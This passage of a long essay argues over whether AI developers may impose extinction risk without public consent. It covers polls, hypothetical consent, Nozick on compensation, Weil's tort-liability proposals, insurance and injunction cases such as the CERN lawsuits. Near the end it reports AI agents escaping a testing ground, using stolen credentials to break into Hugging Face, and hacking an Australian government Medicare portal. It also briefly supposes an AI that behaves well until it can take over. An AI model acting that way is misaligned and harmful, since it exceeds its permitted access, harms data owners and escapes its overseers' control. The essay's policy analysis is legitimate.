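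People who use a chatbot also agree at most to using that product, not to anyone building a superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who gave the 10% estimate, thinks the risk from present models is low.

A mass boycott might slow the companies down, so users may bear a little of the responsibility for what they help to fund. But people can contribute to a danger without consenting to it. A man who buys petrol contributes to climate change, but he has not agreed to let the sea flood his house. Staying away from a protest is even weaker evidence of consent, since one more marcher would hardly change anything.

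### What people would agree to

Doctors operate on unconscious patients without their consent because they assume the patients would agree. Perhaps developers could also rely on hypothetical consent, if they could show that a sensible person would accept the risk.

Philosophers have asked what people would agree to if they had to choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. John Harsanyi assumed that each person would think herself equally likely to end up in anyone's position, and would therefore choose the rules with the highest average well-being. John Rawls assumed that people would not know how likely they were to end up in any position, and argued that they would choose rules that made the worst position as good as possible.

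These rules can give opposite answers about a shared risk. Suppose everyone has 40 years left, and a project has a 10% chance of killing everybody at once but would otherwise give each person ten extra years. If we measure well-being by years of life, Harsanyi's rule favors the project, because it raises each person's expected remaining life from 40 years to 45 (0.9 × 50). Rawls's rule forbids it if we count dying at the launch as the worst position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that such thought experiments help with real risks at all, since not knowing what a technology will do is very different from not knowing who you are.

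Even if everyone agreed about the right answer, their agreement would show only that accepting the risk was reasonable. It may be reasonable for you to sell your house at the price I offer, but I can't move in until you do. Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The contractualist test of whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle has the same limit, because it can show that an act is justified but not that anyone authorised it.

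Doctors may presume that an unconscious patient consents because they can't ask her and are treating her for her own good. If she wakes up and refuses, the presumption ends. Consent to the risk from AI can't be presumed on these grounds, because most of the people exposed to it can be asked and many of them object.

### Majorities and governments

Societies usually settle such disagreements by voting. Parliaments set speed limits and license nuclear reactors knowing that some people may die as a result, and those who lose the vote have to accept the outcome, because no government could work otherwise. A vote on a shared risk of extinction would be fairer than most in one respect, since the majority would face the same risk as everyone else. Such a vote would also answer much of Maheshwari and Nyholm's complaint about arbitrary power.

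A majority can't consent on behalf of the minority. My neighbours can't waive my right not to be killed, however many of them vote to do so, just as they can't consent to surgery on me. A government can sometimes override a right when it has a good enough reason and has followed a fair procedure. But it has to show that the reason is good enough, and a vote alone doesn't show that.

Conscription is the best precedent for overriding the right to life on a large scale. About 16 million Americans served in the Second World War, many of them conscripts, and roughly 400,000, or 2.5%, died. Most people think democracies may impose such a risk to defeat an invader. Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI is over four times as high, and that risk would fall on children as well as soldiers. To justify approving it, a government would need an emergency at least as grave, and an AI race that its own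 companies helped to start is unlikely to qualify.

Voters have also probably never given their governments such a mandate. People choose a party for its policies on many subjects, and AI is rarely the main one. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults trust neither main party to handle AI well, while 23% prefer the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

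### People without a vote

A country can at best authorise a risk to its own citizens. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if every one of them voted for a project that might kill everyone, about 96% of the people in danger would still have had no say.

Governments have partly dealt with this problem for more local hazards. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires its members, most of them European, to notify and consult their neighbours before approving a project, such as a nuclear power station, that is likely to do serious environmental harm across a border. The neighbours can object but have no veto. To consult everyone at risk from AI, a government would have to approach every other country.

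Other countries might also want the technology more than Americans do. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, although worry is high in the West. In 34 of the 37, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Fear in the West therefore doesn't prove that the rest of the world would refuse. But people can feel positive about AI in general without accepting a chance of extinction.

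Children can't consent wherever they live, and about 2.4 billion people are under 18. Parents can agree to risky treatment for a sick child because it is for the child's benefit. They have much less freedom to enter a healthy child in a dangerous experiment for the benefit of others, and US rules for research that offers a child no direct benefit allow at most slightly more than minimal risk. A parent could therefore accept a gamble on superintelligence for a child only if it was a good one for that child, and it would have to be a very good one for a healthy ten-year-old with decades left to live.

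We can't ask future people for their consent. Extinction would leave no future people with rights to waive, but a catastrophe that killed half of humanity would leave survivors whose descendants would live with the consequences. A guardian or commissioner could speak for those descendants and would probably improve the decision, but nobody has given such a person authority to waive the descendants' rights.

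### What people tell pollsters

In a Yahoo/YouGov poll conducted between 23 and 27 October 2025, 20% of respondents thought it very likely that AI "will destroy humanity" at some point in the future, and 34% thought it somewhat likely (53% combined, due to rounding), while 47% thought it unlikely.

The question came up again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Politico and Public First asked about the size of the risk in a poll reported by SmarterArticles. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were, and a survey in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* asked about technology in general.

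| Poll of US adults | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 (1,770 people) | How likely is AI to destroy humanity at some point? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September 2026 (2,064 people) | How great is the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
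| YouGov | How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? | 41% very or somewhat concerned |

The answers depend heavily on the wording. Anyone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity should also worry that some technology will, yet the broader question about technology produced the lowest figure. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because people can be concerned about something they consider very unlikely if it would be terrible enough.

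Some answers are hard to reconcile even within one survey. In October 2025, 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. At least 24% must have called both likely. These people may be sincere, but many had probably not thought about the subject for long.

Americans are more consistent about the pace of development. Labow reports that 64% of 2,140 adults surveyed between 24 and 28 September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. It also found that 86% would require companies to meet independent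 safety standards even if that slowed development, and that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Opinion in some other rich countries looks similar. Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* describes a poll for Politico in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. 45% to 51% thought AI had gone far enough and should slow down, while 31% to 40% wanted more powerful models for the benefits they could bring. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found more mixed feelings worldwide, with excitement and nervousness almost equally common and often felt by the same people.

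None of these surveys could have established consent, even with the opposite results. The pollsters asked people for predictions and opinions, not for permission. A sample of 2,000 people can be used to estimate what a country thinks, but the respondents can't waive the rights of people who weren't surveyed, even if most of the country agrees with them.

People may also have different risks in mind when they answer. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. Extinction would be as bad for the average American as for society, so many respondents were presumably thinking of other risks, such as false information or lost jobs.

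Polls are better evidence that consent is missing than that it has been given. A developer who claims that people have accepted the risk, or would accept it if asked, has to explain why so many say they want development to slow down.

### Making public agreement a condition

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Early signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

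In Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers complain that companies are going ahead without "broad public consent". A survey they commissioned of 2,000 US adults, Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found 64% agreement with the statement's position and 5% support for the status quo, according to thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A campaign's own polling deserves some caution, though the independent polls point the same way.

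"Buy-in" is weaker than consent, and the statement doesn't specify how to measure it or whether the public means Americans or everyone. Even with buy-in, a minority would still face a risk it had rejected. Requiring scientific agreement as well makes this less serious. If scientists broadly agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, the remaining risk should be far below 10%, so the majority would be imposing a much smaller risk on those who objected. Public support without scientific agreement would mean little, since people could be enthusiastic about a system that was going to kill them.

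A deliberative assembly could give "buy-in" a clearer meaning. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, and those chosen hear from experts on different sides, discuss the question and vote. In Ireland, 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion law in 2016 and 2017, and voters approved a constitutional change the following year. An assembly can therefore give people much of the information that a poll does not. That matters for AI, because the public is more likely than experts to answer "don't know" to questions about AI's future effects, as Elon University's *Poll* found in July 2025.

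An assembly could also represent the people whom national votes leave out. A random sample of 100 people from the whole world would include about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. Like a parliament, those 100 people could not waive everyone else's rights. But if most of them rejected the risk after hearing the evidence, it would be very hard to maintain that humanity would accept it.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made a more modest proposal on 30 November 2026. He said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, sets out the compact's four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers'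 work, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. Burnham also said elected governments must shape AI's future.

Under these plans, governments and developers would tell the public about the danger but would not need its agreement. Telling people would help give them the information that consent requires, and independent checks would make it harder for companies to understate the risk. Even a compact signed by every G20 government would leave out Pakistan and Bangladesh, which together have more than 400 million people. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Waiting for other countries also has a drawback at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law,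 despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight.

### Whether earlier technologies waited

Defenders of the industry can reply that inventors have never waited for the public's consent. Nobody held a world vote on electricity, cars or aircraft, all of which have killed people, and we would be much poorer if inventors had needed everyone's permission.

Some cities and countries have decided for themselves whether to allow a risky technology, although worldwide consent would be harder to obtain. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, while a panel of residents studied the danger. The panel recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. Two years later, Austrians voted by a margin of about one percentage point not to switch on a completed nuclear power station, and it has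 never run.

Cars and aircraft caused deaths in separate accidents, so people could learn from the early ones and demand seat belts, driving tests and crash investigations. The public never agreed to the car in advance, but it has had more than a century to change the rules, which nobody could do after an extinction. Testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere is a better comparison, because it spread fallout around the world without the public's consent. Few people now cite it as a model, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop in 1963.

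Medicine already requires consent for much smaller risks than the one Hubinger described. No ethics committee would let a company give a healthy volunteer a pill with a 10% chance of killing her, even if she consented. The argument from past technologies is much stronger if the risk is really one in a billion, because an ordinary regulator could then reasonably approve the project without a vote.

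## Compensation, insurance and injunctions

People who harm others without their consent often compensate them with money. A driver who dents a parked car leaves a note, and her insurer pays for the repair. Developers can't get everyone's consent to a risk of mass death, but perhaps they could pay for imposing it.

### When paying is enough

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks when we may cross another person's boundary if we compensate her, and when others may forbid the act altogether. A person's boundary is the limit her rights place on what others may do to her. Full compensation leaves her no worse off than she would have been without the act. Nozick raises the question while arguing that a minimal state is compatible with natural rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, contends that this argument fails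 at every step, but the question about compensation needs an answer whether or not Warren is right.

If compensation were always enough, anyone could break your arm as long as they paid you for it. Nozick gives several reasons to object, including that you lose the chance to negotiate the price. Suppose a company would pay up to $50,000 to run a pipe under your garden, and you would accept anything above $20,000. If the company has to ask, you will probably settle somewhere in between. If it may dig first and compensate you afterwards, it owes you only $20,000 and keeps the whole $30,000 gain.

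Fear is another reason. Nozick imagines someone announcing that he may break your arm in the next month and will give you $2,000 if he does. You might consider $2,000 fair compensation for a broken arm and still spend the month afraid. Everyone else who heard such a threat would be frightened too, and those whose arms he didn't break would get nothing for their fear. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding acts that people fear even when they know they will be compensated.

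Some injuries can't be compensated with any amount of money. A rule that allowed such injuries only if the victims were compensated would in effect forbid them, because nobody could meet the condition.

Nozick wouldn't forbid every act that lacks consent, since asking everybody first can be impossible or cost more than the act is worth. He would allow some of these acts if they bring great benefits and cause no general fear, and if the person responsible pays for any harm. He admits he has no precise principle for deciding which acts to allow.

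An activity that might kill everyone does badly on these tests. The argument from fear is the weaker one because it depends on what people know. A company that kept its project secret would frighten nobody, and Nozick wonders in a footnote whether someone who imposes a risk could give people tranquillisers instead of compensation. But neither secrecy nor tranquillisers would make death easier to compensate.

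### Price and permission

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways the law can protect an entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must buy it from you at a price you accept, so you can refuse. Under a liability rule, someone can take or destroy it without your consent, as long as they pay a value set by a court or other public body. If the entitlement is inalienable, you may not sell it even if you want to.

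The law can protect the same house in three ways. A neighbour who wants it has to persuade you to sell. The government can take it for a new road if it pays what a court thinks the house is worth. Nobody may buy it from you while you are too drunk to understand the sale. Courts usually issue an injunction, which is an order to stop, when the owner's permission is required, and award damages when only payment is required.

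The main argument for a price rule is that bargaining can be expensive. As *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains, a liability rule lets people who value an entitlement more than its holder does compel its transfer and pay damages, without negotiating first. A factory whose smoke drifts over 10,000 homes could never get every owner to sign a contract, so the law may do better to let it run and make it pay damages.

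A price rule seems to suit AI developers, who can hardly negotiate with 8.2 billion people. But it protects people only if the payer has enough money and someone survives to receive it.

### Why damages fail after mass death

People killed in an accident can't collect compensation. Johnson (2009) points out in *The Black Hole Case* that American common law does not count death itself as a loss to the person who dies. Statutes often let relatives sue for what they have lost, and an estate may recover for pain the victim felt before dying. But someone who instantly kills a person with no family or friends will generally owe no damages. If everyone died at once, there would be no relatives to bring a claim and no court to hear it.

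If a catastrophe left survivors, the company responsible could not pay them the damages it owed. Suppose the catastrophe killed half of humanity, and we value each life at $10 million. The damages would be $41 quadrillion. A company worth $1 trillion that sold everything it owned could pay about $244 for each death.

The threat of damages therefore has little effect on the company's decision beforehand. Suppose that a project by a $1 trillion company has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The expected harm is

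1% × 8.2 billion lives × $10 million = $820 trillion

The expected harm equals about seven years of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. The company can lose at most its own value of $1 trillion, so a 1% chance of losing everything has an expected cost to shareholders of $10 billion, which is 82,000 times smaller than the expected harm. At $10 million a life, killing 100,000 people would already bankrupt the company, and further deaths would not add to its losses.

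Developers would die too, which should deter them more than any lawsuit. But they may accept a worse gamble than other people would if they hope to gain more from success or are more optimistic about the odds.

The $820 trillion is only a rough illustration. Its figure of $10 million per life is close to those American regulators use, which economists derive mostly from the extra pay workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs. People in poorer countries accept far less because they have less money, not because their lives matter less. People also demand much more per unit of risk as the risk grows, and many would refuse a one-in-two chance of death at any price. The total also leaves out future generations and any good the project might do.

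Nozick suggests a way to compensate people for a risk of death while they are still alive. If the law promised $10 million to the estate of anyone the activity killed, a person with a 1% chance of dying could sell that claim today for up to $100,000. The buyer would collect many such claims and make money on the few that paid out. This could work quite well when the risks are independent. With a risk of extinction, all the claims would fall due together, when there was nobody to pay them and nothing to spend the money on, so nobody would buy one.

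### Making smaller accidents pay

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way around this problem. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024), he argues that since nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, courts should collect them earlier, from smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. (Tort law is the part of the law that makes people pay for injuries they cause.)

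Weil wants two changes. The first is strict liability, which would make the developer pay however careful it was. At present, an injured person usually has to prove negligence, which means naming a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and not building the system doesn't count as one. The law already applies strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger.

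The second change concerns punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the injury. Weil would use them to charge developers for catastrophic risks that nobody could insure. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out his formula:

punitive damages = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from the uninsurable risk. C_P is the ordinary compensation for this accident, and C_T is the total ordinary compensation that the developer could have expected to pay. E_P measures how closely the accident is connected with the catastrophe. It is 1 if a precaution that halves the chance of such accidents also halves the chance of catastrophe, and much lower if the precaution barely reduces the chance of catastrophe. E_A is the average of this measure over all the accidents for which the developer could have to pay.

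Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. That means 8,200 expected deaths, so N is $82 billion. The developer also expects ten smaller accidents, each causing $100 million of damage and all equally connected with the catastrophe. After each one, it pays the $100 million and punitive damages of

$82 billion × ($100 million / $1 billion) × 1 = $8.2 billion

Over ten accidents, the developer pays the full $82 billion. A developer that expected this would have good reason to spend billions on making the system safer.

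The formula stops working if the risk is large. At a 1% chance of extinction, the punitive damages for each accident would be $82 trillion. It also works badly if small accidents are rare, as Weil concedes. If the developer expected only a one-in-ten chance of a single $100 million accident, C_T would be $10 million and the bill for that accident would be $820 billion. Nine times out of ten, there would be no accident and the developer would pay nothing. An AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over would cause no earlier accidents for which courts could award damages.

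A company might also put its effort into preventing the small accidents and ignore the large one. Weil would give heavy weight to E_P, so that precautions against the catastrophe save the company the most money. But a jury would then have to estimate how closely a factory accident is connected with the catastrophe. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil accepts that estimating unrealised catastrophic risk is very difficult, but replies that other ways of governing AI face the same problem.

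American law is another obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on a disaster that didn't happen. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the ordinary compensation would be constitutional, and the award in our example is 82 times that compensation.

Even if every legislature adopted the proposal, it would deter developers without compensating most of the people they endanger. The accident's victims would receive billions unless the law directed the money elsewhere, while a farmer in Malawi who faced the same chance of extinction would receive nothing.

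### Insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance before they train or release a powerful model, and to buy more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. An insurer would probably be more cautious than the developer, because it has its own money at stake and is not trying to build a superintelligence. If no insurer offered a policy the developer could afford, the project could not go ahead.

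Insurance would help most with accidents that an insurer could survive. It works by pooling separate risks, so that premiums from thousands of houses that don't burn down cover the loss of the one that does. Pooling fails when the risks are correlated, because everyone claims at once. After extinction nobody would be left to claim, so an insurer that cared only about profit would charge nothing to cover it.

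Nuclear power is the usual model for handling accidents too big for one insurer. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. Together, these sources provide roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of legal liability. If the damage is greater, Congress has promised only to consider what else to do. In 2024 it extended the act to 2065.

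An advantage of the shared fund is that operators who must pay for one another's accidents have a reason to monitor one another's safety. An article in Lawfare proposes shared residual liability for frontier AI firms, which would give companies that now compete on speed a financial interest in stopping a reckless rival.

The cap is a much worse model. At $10 million a life, $16 billion covers 1,600 deaths. Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion, although the radiation killed hardly anyone. Congress set a cap because private companies would not build reactors without one, so the public carries the risk of the worst accidents. A similar cap for AI would protect developers from paying for the disasters that matter most here.

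### Paying everyone in advance

When a risky act might cross somebody's boundary, Nozick sees three options. We can forbid it, allow it if the person responsible compensates those actually harmed, or allow it if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk. Because the dead can't receive compensation, he thinks compensating everyone exposed may be the next best option for risks of death.

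If a life is valued at $10 million, the developer would owe each person $100,000 for a 1% risk of death. If a company worth $1 trillion gave away all its shares equally, each person would get about $122, enough to pay for a risk of one in 82,000. A one-in-a-billion risk, however, would cost only one cent a person, or $82 million in all. Delivering each payment would cost far more than a cent, so the company might do better to spend the money on something people everywhere need, such as vaccines. Advance payment is therefore practical for tiny risks but not for the ones that Hubinger and his colleagues describe.

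Developers could also promise people a share of future profits. In 2020 researchers at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would commit to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Such a promise costs little today and could be worth a great deal if AI transforms the economy. But a company that succeeded might try to get out of it, and people who died before the profits arrived would receive nothing for the risk they had borne.

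Developers might owe people less compensation for the risks of AI, or none, if AI also benefits those people, for example by curing diseases and making goods cheaper. If a flood barrier slightly raises one risk to a village but greatly reduces another, the villagers may have no complaint. But much of what AI companies provide is a product that customers pay for. Selling people a product doesn't compensate them for a risk, just as a baker whose oven might explode doesn't compensate the neighbours by selling them bread.

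Even a gift doesn't give the giver permission to endanger people. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagines a rich man who drops gold bars from an aeroplane on to an island because he has no other way to share his wealth with the islanders. One bar breaks a man's arm. The gold is worth far more to the injured man than his recovery costs, and he may be glad of it on balance, but he still has a complaint against the rich man for choosing to drop it on him without asking. His complaint would be stronger if the bar might have killed him.

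Cash compensation is not consent either. A company that paid everyone $100,000 and then took a 1% chance of killing them would have decided how much to pay them for the risk without asking their permission to impose it.

### Where the law stands

In late 2026, the law on AI accidents is still mostly the ordinary law on defective products and negligence. The European Commission proposed special liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. A revised European directive on defective products, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI. People injured by a defective system won't have to prove negligence. In most cases, though, a company can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This is a generous defence for AI companies, because they don't fully understand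 their own technology.

Rules differ between US states. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not make them pay the victims of a catastrophe. Weil still argued for strict liability, compulsory insurance and his form of punitive damages in a February 2026 talk, announced in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

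Injured people can already sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with a claim against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and the parties agreed to settle the following January. Such cases may make chatbots safer for teenagers, but they would probably do little to reduce the risk of extinction, because a company can fix how its chatbot talks to a distressed boy without learning how to control a superintelligence. E_P in Weil's formula would therefore be close to zero.

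### Asking a court to stop it

If developers can't pay for the harm, the remaining legal option is to stop the act before it happens. Nozick accepts that forbidding an activity can wrong the person who wanted to do it. An epileptic who is forbidden to drive loses something important in a society built around cars, and he might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, so perhaps the rest of us should help pay for his taxis. But Nozick denies that a factory's neighbours must compensate its owner for forbidding a very dangerous process, even if the process might have done no harm. On that view, people who stopped a developer from risking everyone's lives would not owe the developer its lost profits.

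In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner filed a lawsuit in Hawaii against CERN and several American agencies that had helped pay for its Large Hadron Collider. They said the collider might produce a black hole, a strangelet or another particle that would set off a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. They sought an injunction to halt the project until the government had studied its environmental effects.

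In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case because American involvement in the collider was too slight to bring the project under the environmental law. The United States had paid $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and maintained that it had no say in running the collider. The judge did not decide whether the plaintiffs were right.

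Wagner appealed and lost on broader grounds. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury that entitles someone to sue. The judges added that the American agencies' failure to write a report would not cause the end of the world. They also said that a ruling against the agencies could not prevent it, because CERN controlled the machine and the plaintiffs had never properly brought CERN into the case. The ruling does not bind later courts.

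Opponents also failed in Europe. A Swiss court dismissed a case because CERN has immunity there by treaty, and the European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to intervene, without giving reasons.

### How a judge might decide

Johnson thinks courts should be willing to hear such cases. Judges rarely forbid an activity merely because it is dangerous, partly because the police and regulators usually deal with dangers first. But judges have the power to do so, and Johnson's best example is a case from eastern Kentucky. A coal company was removing the pillars that held up its mine, and a railway feared that the hillside would slide on to its tracks. The trial judge refused to intervene, since a landslide would kill people only if a train happened to be passing. In 1946 the appeal court overruled him, saying that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

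Nobody can apply those words literally without bringing back the problem of paralysis, because running a railway also gambles with human life. A more workable American test allows a temporary injunction if the case raises serious questions and refusing the order would cause much greater hardship than granting it. Delaying a collider would idle thousands of physicists, but that hardship is minor compared with the destruction of the Earth. The decision therefore depends on whether the questions are serious, which a judge can't settle by checking the physics.

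Calculating costs and benefits doesn't rescue the judge either. If the loss of the Earth is infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs any benefit. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, tried finite numbers for RHIC, the earlier collider in New York. Johnson then changed two of Posner's guesses to others that seemed equally reasonable:

| Over ten years | Posner | Johnson's alternative |
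|---|---|---|
| Value of the research | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cost of building and running the collider | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Expected loss from extinction, at one in a million | $0.5 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Net result | −$0.1 billion | +$1.1 billion |

Johnson's changes to the calculation made the research look like a great success instead of a waste of money. Posner had valued each life at only $50,000, on the theory that people's concern about a risk shrinks faster than the risk itself when the risk is tiny. Johnson objects that a death is no less a loss because the accident that caused it was unlikely. At the more usual $5 million a life, the deaths of six billion people would cost $30 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that would cost $30 billion, far more than anyone claimed the research was worth.

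Johnson proposes that judges examine the people behind a safety claim instead of the physics. A judge can ask how new the underlying theory is, how likely the scientists are to have made a mistake, whether their colleagues felt free to disagree, and who employs them. The collider's safety case did poorly on several of these questions. In 1999 physicists said that accelerators would be too weak to make black holes for the foreseeable future. In 2001 other theorists suggested that the new collider might make them. The next assurance was that any black holes would evaporate, and when a respected physicist questioned that, CERN turned to a new argument about dense stars. Johnson doesn't conclude that the collider was dangerous, and says he wasn't worried about it. He wants judges to be able to demand documents and question witnesses before deciding.

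A weakness of Johnson's method is that a determined opponent could make almost any large project look suspect, since they all have ambitious staff and loyal colleagues. Johnson knows that if courts stopped everything they couldn't understand, people with frivolous objections could use them to block projects. Evidence of bias should make a judge look for independent experts, but it can't show by itself that a danger is real.

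A case against an AI developer would be stronger in this respect than one against CERN. CERN's physicists denied any risk, while some senior staff at AI developers say the risk is large and that they don't yet know how to control it. Their statements about AI are more credible because they go against their employers' commercial interests. A judge wouldn't need to understand how a company's models work to ask what its staff believe and what plan it has.

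The appeal court's other objection would be harder to answer, because the company could argue that its competitors would carry on if it stopped, so an injunction would not make the plaintiffs safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2007, when it let Massachusetts sue the federal government over climate change even though everyone shares the harm and American rules could only reduce it. That ruling helps plaintiffs where one company adds noticeably to the danger, but an American court could not order a laboratory in China to stop.

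## What AI developers owe the people they expose

Courts rarely stop a dangerous project before it does harm, so a great deal depends on what developers do voluntarily. Philosophers disagree about whether a company may impose a risk of mass death, but much less about how it must behave if it does. Consequentialists (who judge acts by their results), believers in a right against risk, and contractualists can all accept that the company must reduce the risk, find out how large it is, tell people about it, justify it to them, let outsiders check its work, and stop if it can't meet conditions set beforehand. Even if a company does all this, it might still be wrong to build a superintelligence.

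### Reducing the risk and finding out its size

Suppose $10 billion of safety work would lower a project's chance of killing everyone from 1% to 0.9%. That would save 8.2 million lives in expectation, at about $1,220 each, which is less than the best malaria charities spend to save a life. A consequentialist would say the company should spend the money because of the lives it would save. A rights theorist would say that people's rights can be overridden, if at all, only for a sufficient reason, and that saving a rich company $10 billion is not a sufficient reason.

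A company meets this duty if it keeps adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth, as Britain requires of nuclear operators. Setting money aside for lawsuits doesn't count as a precaution. Ziosi and colleagues, following international safety standards, use "risk mitigation" only for measures that make harm less likely or less severe, not for passing the risk to someone else or accepting it.

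The company also has to find out how large the risk is, because ignorance excuses only people who have tried to learn. A chemist who empties a drum of chemicals into a river without asking who drinks from it can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know anyone did. An AI developer therefore has to test its models before building stronger ones, ask independent forecasters for estimates, and work out how people might misuse a system. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically.

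It also means watching what existing systems do, because a developer that is slow to notice what its current agents are doing is badly placed to estimate what more powerful ones might do. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing ground. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had failed to detect the incident for several days and had not released the relevant logs.

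### Telling people about it

People can't protect themselves from a danger, object to it or vote on it if they don't know about it. The developer usually knows first, so it should tell those affected quickly and make sure the message reaches someone who can act on it.

OpenAI faced a small test of this duty in Australia. On 19 June 2026 one of its internal agents, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute and failed, then hacked into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) pieces together what happened next from documents tabled in parliament:

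| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and takes public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after searching billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff first see the email |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it |
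| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public |

OpenAI said that it notified officials after discovering the activity (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). It did, but it emailed them at least 29 days after the discovery. European law gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator about most breaches of personal data, and California gives AI developers 15 days to report the most serious kinds of safety incident. Neither rule covered this case, but both show that lawmakers think companies can report faster.

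Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and that the impact was "relatively minor", although he called the delay utterly unacceptable (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)). But nobody in Canberra could know in August that the damage was slight. When Anthony Albanese announced the breach, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), forensic investigators were still trying to establish which other government systems the agent had affected, using evidence that was three months old.

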